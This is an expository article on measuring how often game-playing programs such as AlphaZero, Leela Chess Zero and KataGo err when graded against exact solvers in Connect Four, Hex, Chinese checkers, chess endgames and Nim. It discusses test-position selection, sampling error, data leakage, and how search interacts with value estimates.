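The solver's defence matters in games that the learner should win. Number the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board 1 to 9 by rows, and suppose X opens at 1, O replies at 2, which loses, and X takes 5. X now threatens to win at 9. A solver that tries to delay defeat will block there, leaving X five legal moves, of which only 4 and 7 keep the win, by creating two threats at once. But a solver that doesn't know the distances to the end of the game, and picks one of O's six moves at random, fails to block five times out of six, and X can then win without finding the double threat.

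In Hex, MoHex doesn't return the distance to the end of the game, so it has no measure of which losing move would delay defeat longest. A learner might win from a winning opening against MoHex but fail against an opponent that resisted for longer. Pons's Connect Four solver avoids this problem in lost positions but not in drawn ones, where all drawing moves score 0 and the score gives no basis for choosing the one that is hardest to answer.

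Brooks's matchbox simulation suggested that a match against a perfect player covers only a small part of noughts and crosses. A drawn game has nine moves, five by the first player and four by the second, so one drawn game from each side tests nine of the learner's moves. Two of these, the opening move and the move into the last empty square, can't be wrong. If neither player varies its choices, further games repeat the same moves and leave thousands of other positions untested. A perfect opponent that varied its moves would reach more of these positions, but never those that follow a mistake of its own.

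Epstein (1993), in *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search*, found the same pattern as Brooks in a version of noughts and crosses where three in a row loses. This game is also a draw with best play. A program called Hoyle trained against a perfect player until it drew ten games in a row. Epstein then switched off its learning and tested it in five runs, each with 20 games against each of four opponents. Hoyle lost no games to the perfect player, but it lost 12% of its games against a slightly imperfect expert, 18% against a novice and 19% against a random player.

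Epstein calls the share of games won or drawn "reliability", and the share won against fallible opponents "power". Power does not measure correct play. In a 10,000-game tournament, the perfect player won only 16% of its games against the expert. Hoyle, after training against a random player, won 41% against the same expert but lost 34%. A perfect player need not choose the drawing moves most likely to provoke mistakes, and outcome-based measures do not count this in its favor when it does. Anderson and colleagues call this "speculative play" and leave it out of their definition of a blunder. To test reliability more thoroughly than any single opponent could, Ahmad and colleagues propose playing the learner against every possible sequence of replies and counting how often it achieves the game value.

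## Which positions to test

A percentage of correct moves describes a player on a particular set of positions, and another set can give a different picture. Kong and colleagues marked the same programs on the moves of their own games and on positions reached by random legal moves. In Connect Four, their standard AlphaZero chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time in its own games, but in only 33 of 56 random positions, or 59%. For the version that had also trained on solver answers, the choice of positions even decided which Chomp board looked harder:

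| Chomp board | Correct in its own games | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 10 | 1,065 of 1,123 (94.8%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| 10 by 11 | 793 of 793 (100%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The results are consistent because, on the larger board, the program's own moves led only to positions it handled perfectly, while random moves led to others that it didn't. The first column is the right measure of how the program plays against itself, but an evaluator needs something closer to the second to find out how much of the game it has learned.

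### Where the positions come from

The most complete test covers every legal position. This is easy in noughts and crosses, which has 5,478, but a program choosing a thousand moves per second would need more than 140 years to cover every position in Connect Four.

Sampling at random from the full list of positions would save the time but produce an odd test. Böck counted Connect Four positions by the number of discs on the board and found about 261,000 with up to eight discs and 22 billion with exactly 22. A random draw from the full list would produce a position from the first eight moves about once in 17 million attempts, although every game passes through several such positions. A fifth of the positions with 22 discs are finished games, which have no move left to test.

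Random play produces more openings. Boige and colleagues took 1,500 Connect Four positions from games in which both sides moved at random. Such games vary widely but tend to end early, so they balanced the sample by the number of moves already played and the number remaining. They took another 1,500 positions from games that the solver played against itself with occasional random moves. These positions are closer to what a competent player would face. Without the random moves, both sides would play perfectly, and every position would be won for the first player and lost for the second. The set would then contain no draws, and no move by the second player could be a mistake.

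For Hex, where the solver is much slower, they made do with 445 positions from random play and did not sort them.

The Connect Four positions are sorted into three stages and three levels of difficulty, following the test sets that Pascal Pons published with his solver. *Training a Connect Four Agent*, a tutorial for AlphaZero.jl, an open-source version of AlphaZero, gives the boundaries. The stage depends on how many moves the players have made, and the difficulty on how many more the game will last with perfect play. Only six of the nine combinations are possible because the board holds 42 discs.

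| Moves played | Fewer than 14 to come | 14 to 28 to come | More than 28 to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 | Easy opening | Medium opening | Hard opening |
| 15 to 28 | Easy middle game | Medium middle game | Impossible |
| More than 28 | Easy ending | Impossible | Impossible |

The tutorial's agent made few mistakes that a player could detect by looking up to 14 moves ahead, but it was weaker in openings and in long-range decisions. An average over all six groups would have hidden this difference, and would also have depended on how many positions each group contributed. "Hard" here refers only to how far ahead a search may have to look to see the result, so a position can be hard even if almost every move keeps the win.

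Positions can also come from games between strong players. Daliri (2022), in *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, took them from games involving MoHex because competitive play reaches only some of the legal positions. Daliri merged identical positions reached by different move orders and kept only those with at least one winning move. MoHex has a command that lists winning moves, but the list can be incomplete, so a learner could be marked wrong for a correct move. Daliri instead had MoHex solve the position after each legal move, starting with the fullest boards so that later calculations could reuse the results.

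Testing a program on these positions took about a twentieth of the time a match takes. But Daliri also selected positions that were hard enough to reveal differences between programs. A score on such a set is therefore useful for ranking programs but doesn't give a good estimate of how often any of them would go wrong in a normal game.

### A small game with every answer known

Ahmad and colleagues used a version of Chinese checkers small enough to test every position, so they didn't have to choose among them. Two players start with three pieces each in opposite corners of a four-by-four board, and each tries to fill the other's corner. A piece steps to an adjacent empty square or hops over neighbouring pieces, and there are no captures. There are 560 ways to place one player's pieces, 286 ways to place the other's on the remaining squares, and either player may be next to move, which makes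 320,320 positions.

Legal play can't reach 10,868 of these positions. Each player wins 154,726 of the rest. The first player wins from the starting position. The totals are equal because turning the board round and swapping the colours converts a win for one player into a win for the other. This symmetry also meant that the researchers needed to test the agent on only half of the positions.

They trained an AlphaZero agent for 50 rounds of 800 games and devised a measure for each of Allis's three levels of solution.

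An ultra-weak solution is measured by how often the agent's games against itself end in the correct result. By the twelfth round, the first player was winning every game. This is a lenient test, because mistakes by the two sides can cancel out, as they did in the Connect Four game that the correct player won despite five mistakes. The test also became easier during training, because the second player came to offer very little resistance. After the twentieth round, games lasted only about five turns, and the shortest possible win takes three. Ahmad and colleagues think that once the agent had learned that the second player always loses, it treated all of that player's moves as equally bad and often picked ones that ended the game sooner.

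The measure for a weak solution is stricter. The researchers let the agent play first, with 1,024 search simulations per move, and followed every legal reply by the second player at every turn. They then calculated the share of these lines of play that the agent won.

| Training rounds | Lines won | Different positions reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 147,813 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 45,390 |
| 20 | 98.0% | 22,633 |
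| 30 | 97.5% | 35,272 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 25,236 |

A weak solution would score 100%, so the agent came close but did not solve the game. It is more surprising that an agent that had learned nothing scored 88.6%. This is probably partly because even an untrained agent searches, and a search will often find a win in such a short game. The measure is also generous, because it counts every line equally and most lines contain bad replies. Suppose the second player has ten possible replies on each of three turns, and only one sequence of three replies beats the agent. The agent wins 999 of the 1,000 lines, but an opponent who knows that sequence can beat it every time.

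The score should therefore be compared with a baseline of 88.6%. Training reduced the share of lines that the agent failed to win from 11.4% to about 2%, removing roughly four fifths of the failures. This is a real improvement, but less impressive than "98%" suggests to someone who assumes that a beginner would score near zero. The share of lines won also differs from the agent's chance of beating a random opponent, because a reply that leads to a long game with many branches counts for more than one that ends the game quickly.

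Ahmad and colleagues wonder whether to count only lines in which the opponent plays well, because self-play prepares the agent for sensible opponents. In this game, that would require a finer standard than game value. As long as the first player makes no mistake, every reply by the second player loses, so all replies have the same value.

Lines are a better test than single positions because an agent could choose correctly in every position except the first and still lose every game. It would score almost perfectly on single positions but play no winning lines.

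Measuring a strong solution meant testing the agent's forecasts and moves over all positions. Both were nearly perfect in the positions the agent could reach with its own strategy, and less accurate over the whole game. After training, the reachable positions made up only about a tenth of the legal ones. Each version of the agent had a different tenth, because each version's moves rule out different parts of the game. So if two versions score 99% and 98% on the positions each can reach, the first is not necessarily the better player.

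### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

In *Evaluating AlphaZero in a Strongly Solved Game*, Karki (2024) trained new agents on the same game and sorted the test positions by how close they were to those the agent had met in training. The "seen" set had 7,632 positions from the training games. The "neighbouring" set had 30,317 that were one move away from a seen position but had never come up in training. A further 10,000 came from the rest of the game. Karki used only positions in which some moves win and others lose.

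The agent predicted the result most accurately on positions it had seen, less accurately on their neighbours and least accurately on the rest. The order was the same on a five-by-five board with six pieces per player, a game with 9.6 billion positions. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, since Karki describes the last group as more complex as well as less often seen.

The four-by-four agent's match results depended on its opponent. After 50 rounds of training, it won 98 of 100 games as first player against the strongest opponent that used tree search with random playouts. Against a perfect player, it won between 66 and 88, depending on how much it searched. The perfect player moved at random when it was losing, so it was no harder to beat than the other opponent until the agent made a mistake, after which it never gave the agent another chance to win.

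Karki then built an opponent that steered the agent towards positions it played badly. With the smallest search budget, 32 simulations per move, the agent made these mistakes:

| Type of position | Mistakes | Different positions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 4 | 3 |
| Neighbouring | 44 | 4 |
| Other | 8 | 6 |

The neighbouring positions have by far the most mistakes if every mistake counts, but nearly all of those 44 are repeats. If each position counts only once, the "other" group has the most. Counting every mistake is right for predicting results against this particular opponent, but counting each position once is better for finding gaps in the agent's knowledge. With 2,048 simulations per move, the total fell to seven mistakes in four positions.

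An ordinary search-based opponent also led the agent into mistakes in four positions, but it failed to exploit them and the agent recovered. The match results alone would not have revealed these mistakes.

### Difficulty, skill and time

The mix of positions matters for people too. Anderson and colleagues used chess tables to study what best predicts whether a player will make a mistake. Their main measure of difficulty was blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. They also counted how many of the opponent's replies would be mistakes, reasoning that a bad move is harder to recognise if the opponent would struggle to punish it.

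For the main test, they took 6.6 million moves from the 320,000 most common positions in online games with three minutes per player. They sampled 600,000 of these moves, half of them mistakes, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then used a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple questions, to predict which moves were mistakes.

| Information given | Correct predictions |
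|---|---|
| Time the player had left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Difficulty was by far the best predictor of errors, and adding skill and time did not improve the predictions. Among online players rated from 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did.

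Skill still matters. By the Elo formula, a 600-point lead gives an expected score of 97% per game, because small differences on each move add up. The comparison also depends on how much each factor varied in the data, and ratings would have been more informative in a sample that included both beginners and grandmasters. Blunder potential also has a built-in advantage as a predictor, since even a player who moved at random would make more mistakes in positions where more of the available moves are mistakes.

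Skill counted for more when the researchers held the exact position fixed, which they did for the 25 positions with over 500 recorded mistakes each. Predictions from a player's rating alone were correct 62% of the time, compared with 54% from the player's remaining time and 63% from both together. So a comparison between players is much more sensitive if they face the same positions.

The choice of positions can decide the ranking. In some of the most common endings the error rate barely changed with rating, and in a few it rose, so that stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. An evaluator who tested only those few would rank the players in reverse order. In the examples given, the stronger players already had a forced win, so they weren't taking risks for a better result. Anderson and colleagues don't explain the effect.

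### How many positions are enough

A player's score on a sample also varies by luck. If it is right in a share p of n independently chosen positions, the standard error of the score is

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For a score of 90%, the standard error is 3 points with 100 positions, 1.4 with 445 and 0.8 with 1,500. Dividing the 1,500 into six equal groups brings it back up to 1.9 points for each group.

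Kong and colleagues tested few enough random Connect Four positions for sampling error to matter. Standard AlphaZero was right in 33 of 56, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and the version trained on solver answers was right in 43 of 56. The 18-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so it's decent evidence of an improvement but a poor estimate of its size.

The formula fails for a perfect score, where it gives an error of zero. The program answered all 34 positions correctly on the smaller Chomp board, but it could still make a fair number of mistakes in other positions. A program that erred in 8% of such positions would get 34 out of 34 right about 6% of the time.

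Testing two players on the same positions makes the comparison more precise, because only the positions where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose they score 93% and 90% on 1,500 positions, with 60 that only the better player gets right and 15 that only the weaker player gets right. The standard error of the 3-point difference is then about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.0 if each player were tested on a separate sample of 1,500.

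All of this assumes that positions are independent, but moves from the same game are not. Kong and colleagues' 78.5% comes from 2,165 moves, which would give a standard error of 0.9 points if the moves were independent, but they come from only 60 games. AlphaZero.jl monitors repetition with a redundancy score, 1 − u/n, where n is the number of positions encountered and u is the number of different ones. In the extreme case, where two programs play the same 36-move game a hundred times, the redundancy is 0.99 and the match contains no more information than its first game.

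Mirror images are less obvious duplicates. A Connect Four position and its reflection have the same value, and Boige and colleagues' networks average their outputs over both versions, so they treat the two alike. If a set of 1,500 positions were made up of 750 such pairs, the standard error for a score of 90% would be 1.1 points instead of 0.8. Chess endings without castling come in groups of up to four equivalent positions, because an evaluator can reflect the board left to right, top to bottom with the colours swapped, or both. Anderson and colleagues merged these groups to get more data on each position.

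The same method can produce a better or worse player depending on its random starting point, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation between training runs. Boige and colleagues therefore trained their own learner 20 times on each game and every AlphaZero version five times.

### Test positions that leak into training

If an agent has already seen the test positions, its score may reflect memory more than understanding. Some overlap is unavoidable in self-play, because every training game starts from the same position and passes through the common openings. But the agent learns only how its own game ended, not the right answer for each position. In Karki's training data, the game's result agreed with the solver about 75% of the time, and the agent's forecasts for positions it had seen were more accurate than the results it had learned from.

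Exposing an agent to the solver's answers before testing is a more serious problem. Karki also trained an agent on the solver's values for the seen positions before self-play, so those positions could not test what the agent could work out for itself. Karki judged this agent by its games against the hostile opponent instead.

An overlap between training and test positions matters more in a small game than in a large one. To check that a network of this kind could learn the five-by-five game, Karki trained one on solver answers for 36.7 million random positions, then tested it on positions from the self-play games. It got 94% right. The training had covered at most 0.4% of the game, so memorization can explain very little of that score. The same amount of training on the four-by-four board would have gone through the whole game more than a hundred times, so a high score there would have shown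 only that the network could memorize the answers.

A test set should exclude positions very similar to those used in training, as well as exact copies. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image-generating networks to choose moves from pictures of the board. They put all chess positions from the same game in either the training set or the test set.

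They also measured how well copying alone would do. For each chess puzzle in the test, they found the most similar training position and played its move. The "far" puzzles in the table differ from the nearest training position on 13 to 16 squares.

| Method | All test puzzles | Far puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Copying the nearest training position | 18.6% | 8.7% |
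| Trained image network | 56.0% | 50.4% |

Copying does three times as well as chance on the full set, so similar positions do help predict the answer. But copying loses more than half its success on the far puzzles, while the network loses only a tenth. This is strong evidence that the network does more than recall similar boards. The check takes little effort and would work just as well with answers from an exact solver.

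Information can also leak through the people who run the tests. AlphaZero.jl's tutorial points out that its agent never meets the benchmark opponents during training and so can't learn from them. But the developer tried different search settings for the agent and kept those that scored best against one of those opponents, a program that looks five moves ahead. The agent's results against that program therefore somewhat overstate its strength.

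## Connect Four, Hex and chess endgames: strong players that still err

AlphaZero uses most of its computing time for tree search, both in training and in play. To find out how much tree search a learner needs, Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a learner that trains without any. They used their exact solvers for Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex to grade both.

The simpler method, approximate value iteration, trains a network that outputs only a value estimate. To choose a move, the program tries every legal move, estimates the value of each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. In training it also plays a random move 30% of the time, so that it sees more of the game. Leaving out the discount factor, the network learns to give each position s the value

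y = the largest value of −V(s′), over all positions s′ that one move can reach from s,

where V is the network's current estimate, or the true result if the move ends the game. This is backward induction with guesses in place of known values. At first, only the targets one move from the end are reliable. Once the network has learned those, the targets two moves from the end improve, and so on back towards the opening.

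AlphaZero instead learns from the final result, which includes the effect of any later mistakes. If a player in a won position tries an exploratory move and loses, AlphaZero records the position as a loss. Approximate value iteration records the value of the best available move, so the exploratory move does no harm if the estimates one move later are right. If they are wrong, the network learns from its own errors, and researchers have long worried that such errors can compound until training fails. That did not happen in any of the 20 runs on each game. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors partly cancel, because an estimate that is too high for one player becomes too low for the other one move earlier.

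Both learners had the same basic network, the same number of training examples and 2.4 million updates. The researchers trained versions of AlphaZero with 32 to 512 simulations per move. The table compares the simpler method with AlphaZero, using the 512-simulation version for the match and the count of evaluations.

| Measure | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Lower than every AlphaZero version | Lower than every AlphaZero version |
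| Regret | Close to the best AlphaZero versions | Lower than every AlphaZero version |
| Error rate against the solver | Close to the best AlphaZero versions | Lower than every AlphaZero version |
| Match score, from −1 to +1 | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move | At most 7, against 512 | At most 49, against 512 |
| Training time | About 2 hours, against 2 days | About 20 hours, against 4 days |

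The paper plots the first three measures as curves without stating their final values, so the comparison shows how the players rank but not the size of the gaps between them. The training times are only a rough guide because they come from different machines.

The simpler method's match score of −0.09 in Connect Four means that it took 45.5% of the points, a deficit of about 30 Elo. In Hex it won 69% of the games, a lead of about 140 Elo.

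The Hex score also sets a minimum for AlphaZero's error rate. Hex has no draws, and the players swapped sides after each opening, so each had the winning side in exactly half the games. If a is the share of those games that the simpler method failed to win, and b is the same share for AlphaZero, the simpler method's match score is b − a. Its score of 0.38 means that AlphaZero, even with 512 simulations per move, lost at least 38% of the games it should have won. The Connect Four score sets a much lower minimum for the simpler method. A perfect player that took both sides of every opening would score at least 0, and a single game can fall short of its game value by at most 2 points, so a score of −0.09 means that the simpler method got a worse result than it should have in at least 4.5% of its games. The true figure could be much higher, because AlphaZero's own mistakes would have offset some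 of the simpler method's.

### Separating the forecast from the search

AlphaZero did slightly better in the Connect Four match, but its value estimates were less accurate than its opponent's. This suggests that its advantage came from searching further ahead rather than from evaluating positions better.

To test this, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's policy and number of simulations but replaced its value estimates with those of the simpler method. The error rate against the solver fell at every search budget in both games. They also tested both sets of values in a plain look-ahead search without the policy. Searching deeper helped both, but the simpler method's values remained clearly better. A match between the original players could not have separated the two causes, because its score depends on both the quality of the value estimates and the amount of search.

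The raw value error is a slightly unfair measure of AlphaZero, which learns from games between fallible players. If such players win 80% of games from a won position, draw 10% and lose 10%, the best forecast is 0.7. The solver's value is 1, so a network that had learned its training data perfectly would still have an error of 0.3. The transplant is better evidence because it measures how useful the estimates are when a program chooses moves with them.

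A baseline can also perform poorly because of a poor implementation. To check for this, the researchers tested an independently developed Connect Four agent from AlphaZero.jl, which performed about as well as their own best AlphaZero agent. It used a different network and training procedure, so the result shows only that their version was not unusually weak.

A larger network may not improve AlphaZero's forecasts of a game's result. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) trained Connect Four agents of many sizes and compared them with Pons's solver on positions from random games. As the networks grew, their policies came closer to the solver's choices, though they were still far from perfect. The error of their value estimates fell at first and then rose, which an evaluator who looked only at their moves would miss. Random games contain many positions that a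 strong player would never reach, so the largest networks may still forecast their own games well.

The simpler method lost to MiniZero, an open AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move, in both Othello and nine-by-nine Go. MiniZero played better when Boige and colleagues put the simpler method's values into its search. They had no exact solver for either game, so they could not tell how far any of these players was from perfect play.

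### Connect Four by stage and difficulty

The AlphaZero.jl benchmark covers the six groups of Connect Four positions, from easy endings to hard openings, and does not penalise slow wins. The tutorial's agent trains for 15 rounds of 5,000 games each and uses 600 simulations per move. Each round takes one or two hours on a desktop computer.

The tutorial plots the error rates of the full agent, which uses search, but doesn't list the numbers. The developer, Jonathan Laurent, gave rough figures in a forum discussion, *New Alpha zero replica*. He expected an agent to get close to 0% mistakes on the easy sets, but said his own full agent "barely reaches 20%" on the hardest sets. He was probably describing an earlier version, whose network had about 470,000 parameters instead of 1.6 million. The tutorial for the larger network still reports weakness in openings and long-range decisions.

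The tutorial gives only match results for the network alone, and these do not show how many mistakes it made. Before training, the network won no games against the two test opponents. After training, it was much stronger than a program that looks five moves ahead, although it did not look ahead itself.

A programmer in the forum discussion had written a small AlphaZero replica and trained it for six hours. Judged by a solver, its network without search made mistakes in 5% to 10% of positions in the hardest AlphaZero.jl test sets. Laurent's 20% error rate with search does not show that search makes a player worse, because the two programs differed in their networks, their training and the way they ran the search. The programmer had found that running 32 search processes at once, as Laurent did, weakened play considerably.

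The same replica, with search, beat a perfect solver when it moved first. Laurent was surprised that a player with so many known weaknesses could win even one such game. The programmer argued that training makes the network very strong along a few lines of play, and that a player that can keep the opponent on one of those lines doesn't need to understand the rest of the game. Laurent doubted this, because the agent would first have had to discover a perfect opponent's line by exploring.

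A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. To beat a solver that delays defeat for as long as possible, the first player has to make 21 moves without giving up the win. A player with a 5% chance of a mistake on each move would win 34% of such games (0.95^21), and one with a 10% chance would win 11%. The agent's true chance of winning was probably higher, because the hardest positions make up only part of a game and search should correct some of the network's mistakes. One win is therefore compatible with a substantial error rate elsewhere. Laurent proposed adding randomness to the opponent's play, which would force the agent off its familiar lines.

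### Leela Chess Zero in small endings

Chess tablebases allow a much larger test. In 2021, Haque and colleagues had Leela Chess Zero choose a move in more than 20 million endgame positions. The program has changed a great deal since then, so the counts below don't measure its present strength. But few other tests show as clearly how training and search each reduce mistakes.

In the four-piece endings they chose, each side has a king and one other piece, and each side wins at least some positions. They compared a weak and a strong network from the same training run. The weak one, taken after 60 updates, had a self-play rating of 1717, and the strong one was rated 3062. Each network chose moves without search and with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela used 800 in its training games. The table gives the strong network's mistakes.

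| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Network alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
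| **All six** | **20,633,233** | **47,581** | **714** | **249** | **89** |

Without search, the strong network made a mistake in 0.23% of the positions. Searching with 400 simulations cut its mistakes by a factor of 67, and 1,600 simulations cut them by a factor of more than 500. In three-piece endings it made five mistakes without search and none with search.

Training mattered at least as much as search. Without search, the weak network made a mistake in 10% of the four-piece positions. Using 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.39%, still more than the strong network's 0.23% without search. Search cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 26 and the strong network's by a factor of more than 500. The difference makes sense because search relies on the network both to suggest moves and to judge the resulting positions.

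The paper's error counts are more reliable than some of its percentages. For won positions in the pawn-versus-rook ending, it gives an error rate of 0.20% without search and 0.41% with 400 simulations. A rate of 0.41% would mean thousands of mistakes, but the program made only 196 in the whole ending.

Haque and colleagues extended the test to a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. In a sample of 830,716 positions, the strong network erred in 1.86% without search and in 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. Search reduced the errors 67-fold, compared with more than 500-fold in the four-piece endings. This trend may not extend to positions with more pieces, because the researchers chose the five-piece ending partly for its difficulty, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra piece from that of the ending's difficulty.

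### When search overrules the right move

Search usually corrects the policy's mistakes. In one queen-versus-queen position, the policy gave a drawing move a probability of 10.7% and the winning move 9.7%. The value estimates were 0.01 after the drawing move and 0.35 after the winning one, so the search switched to the right move after a few simulations.

The opposite can also happen. Consider a position in which White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White is to move. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins. Moving the king to b3 only draws. Haque and colleagues give the network's opinions of the two moves:

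| Move | True result | Policy probability | Value estimate after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to d4 | Win | 35.6% | 0.105 |
| King to b3 | Draw | 34.8% | 0.146 |

The policy alone plays the winning move, by a small margin. In an AlphaZero-style search, each simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average of the value estimates found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations through the current position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula shrinks as n grows, so in a long search Q determines which move is chosen.

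Suppose c is 3, the value Boige and colleagues used, and the search has tried each of the two moves 100 times out of 400. The second part is then 0.212 for the pawn move and 0.207 for the king move, a difference of 0.005. The initial value estimates favour the king move by 0.04, which outweighs the small preference for the pawn move in the policy.

The search must look far ahead to correct the value estimates. In the winning line that Haque and colleagues show, both pawns promote to queens. White then checks from d3, c3 and a1. The last check drives the black king off the first row, and White captures the queen behind it. The network's estimates stay close to a draw for most of this line. They rise above 0.99 only after White's eighth move, when Black can no longer avoid losing the queen.

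With 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, the program plays the drawing king move. At about 2,200, the search reaches enough clearly won positions after the pawn move to raise that move's average sharply, and from 2,700 onwards the program plays the winning move. A test that stopped at 1,600 simulations would suggest that search makes this decision worse, which is true for the numbers tested but not for 2,700 or more.

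In 19 four-piece positions, the network alone was right and all three searches were wrong. Such cases are extremely rare among all the positions, but they make up about a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations. Seven of the 19 repeat another position on the list with the colours swapped, so there are 12 different positions. The five-piece sample contains 27 more cases.

In a more extreme case among those five-piece positions, the policy selects a winning rook move, and the search selects the same move for the first 36 simulations. The search then switches to drawing moves and selects a winning move again only after 80,187 simulations, a hundred times the budget used in training.

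### Later networks

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) repeated the chess test with newer versions of both programs. Without search, Leela made a mistake in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. In four endings where the programs had differed most, searches of up to 400 positions removed most of the mistakes and narrowed the gap.

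These rates are higher than those from 2021, but a change in settings is a much more likely cause than a decline in Leela's network. The researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850 to make them similar in strength, and their averages include six five-piece endings. The mix of endings explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also differ in endings that both studies tested. With king and queen against king, the strong 2021 network made no mistakes without search, while the 2023 version made 173.

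The test revealed a peculiar weakness in Stockfish's network. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Human players seldom miss the chance to capture a last pawn, so a tester relying on human ideas of difficulty might have left these positions out.

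Leela's developers have since switched to a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. The older networks passed information between neighbouring squares, so they needed at least seven steps to connect opposite corners of the board. A transformer can connect distant squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the best new network, BT4, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than the best older one. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) adds that accuracy on chess puzzles has risen steadily with the size of the new networks. Both results make fewer endgame mistakes likely, but measuring how many remain would require running the new networks on the tablebase positions.

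### Mistakes that survive search

In the Connect Four and chess tests, players that used search rarely made mistakes that a short look-ahead could expose. Haque and colleagues measured this with "decision depth", which for a won position is the number of moves to checkmate, counting each side's moves separately. For a drawn position, it is the longest checkmate that can follow a losing move. In the queen-versus-rook ending, the network alone made mistakes at a wide range of depths, but adding search with 400 simulations removed the shallow ones.

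In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) put the boundary at a decision depth of 35 and report that a small search removes every error below it. This can't be true of all the endings, because a search of 1,600 simulations fails on the pawn position above, which has a depth of 33, and a search of 400 fails on a queen-versus-queen position with a depth of 23.

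A long proof alone doesn't cause a mistake, either. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 moves, counting both sides, and Leela picked a winning move there from the start of its search. It didn't need to see the checkmate, because its value estimate already rated the right move highest. The dangerous positions are those where the estimates favour the wrong move and only a deep search would correct them. If the estimates are wrong but the proof is short, the search soon reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

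Boige and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation in Connect Four and Hex, because transplanting better value estimates reduced mistakes without any extra search. The chess evidence comes mostly from individual positions, so it shows how the failure happens more clearly than how often this explanation accounts for mistakes.

Rarity may explain some of the bad estimates. In the chess endings, the network without search made mistakes most often at decision depths that few positions have, even when the depth was low. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Connect Four, where AlphaZero's value estimates improved first on the most frequent positions. The two findings are consistent, but a tablebase lists each position once, so its counts don't show how often a position comes up in play. Haque and colleagues left it to future work to count how often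 each depth occurred in Leela's training games.

A practical amount of extra search does not always solve the problem. The 2024 study also tested KataGo, a leading Go program built on AlphaZero's methods, on endgames that divide into separate regions, which allows a solver to calculate the exact result. In 120 positions that White could win by half a point, the solver won every game as White, while KataGo, searching 100 positions per move, lost 11. In one position with a single winning move, KataGo searched up to 200,000 positions but kept switching between three losing moves. It estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although the position was a forced win.

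## Nim and Chomp: rising ratings without correct moves

Search removed nearly all of Leela's endgame mistakes because the network usually guided it well. In Nim, an AlphaZero-style network can fail to guide search usefully even on a small board. Zhou and Riis trained such a program on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the largest added heaps of 11 and 13. The nim-sum identifies every winning move, so they could grade the network throughout training.

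| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Possible opening moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating | Rose quickly | Rose more slowly | Rose, then levelled off after about 420 rounds |
| Policy's favourite move | Much better than random | Smaller advantage | Almost the same as random |
| Accuracy of value network | 90% | Over 60% | About 50% |

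The ratings come from matches between each new version of the program and all the earlier ones. In seven-heap Nim, the ratings show that the program got better at beating earlier versions for much of its training, but its network hardly learned to recognise a winning move.

The opening position of the seven-heap game has a nim-sum of 15. The first player can win by taking three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis list seven from the heap of nine instead of three, but that leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses.) The trained policy gave nearly the same probability to every move, and the value estimates were all close to zero. After 4 million simulations, 1.15% of the search's visits had gone to the winning move from the heap of eleven and 0.65% to the one from the heap of thirteen. Dividing the visits equally among the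 49 moves would have given each 2%.

A program can still gain rating points in this state. Nim has no draws, so every mistake reverses the result, and the player who makes the last mistake loses. Near the end, a search can reach the final position without help from the network. If one version plays correctly once six counters are left and another only once five are left, the first will tend to win, even if both move at random before that. Most of the 645,120 positions have many more counters, so accuracy over the whole game would barely change. This is a likely explanation of the rising ratings, and measuring accuracy separately for each number of counters would test it.

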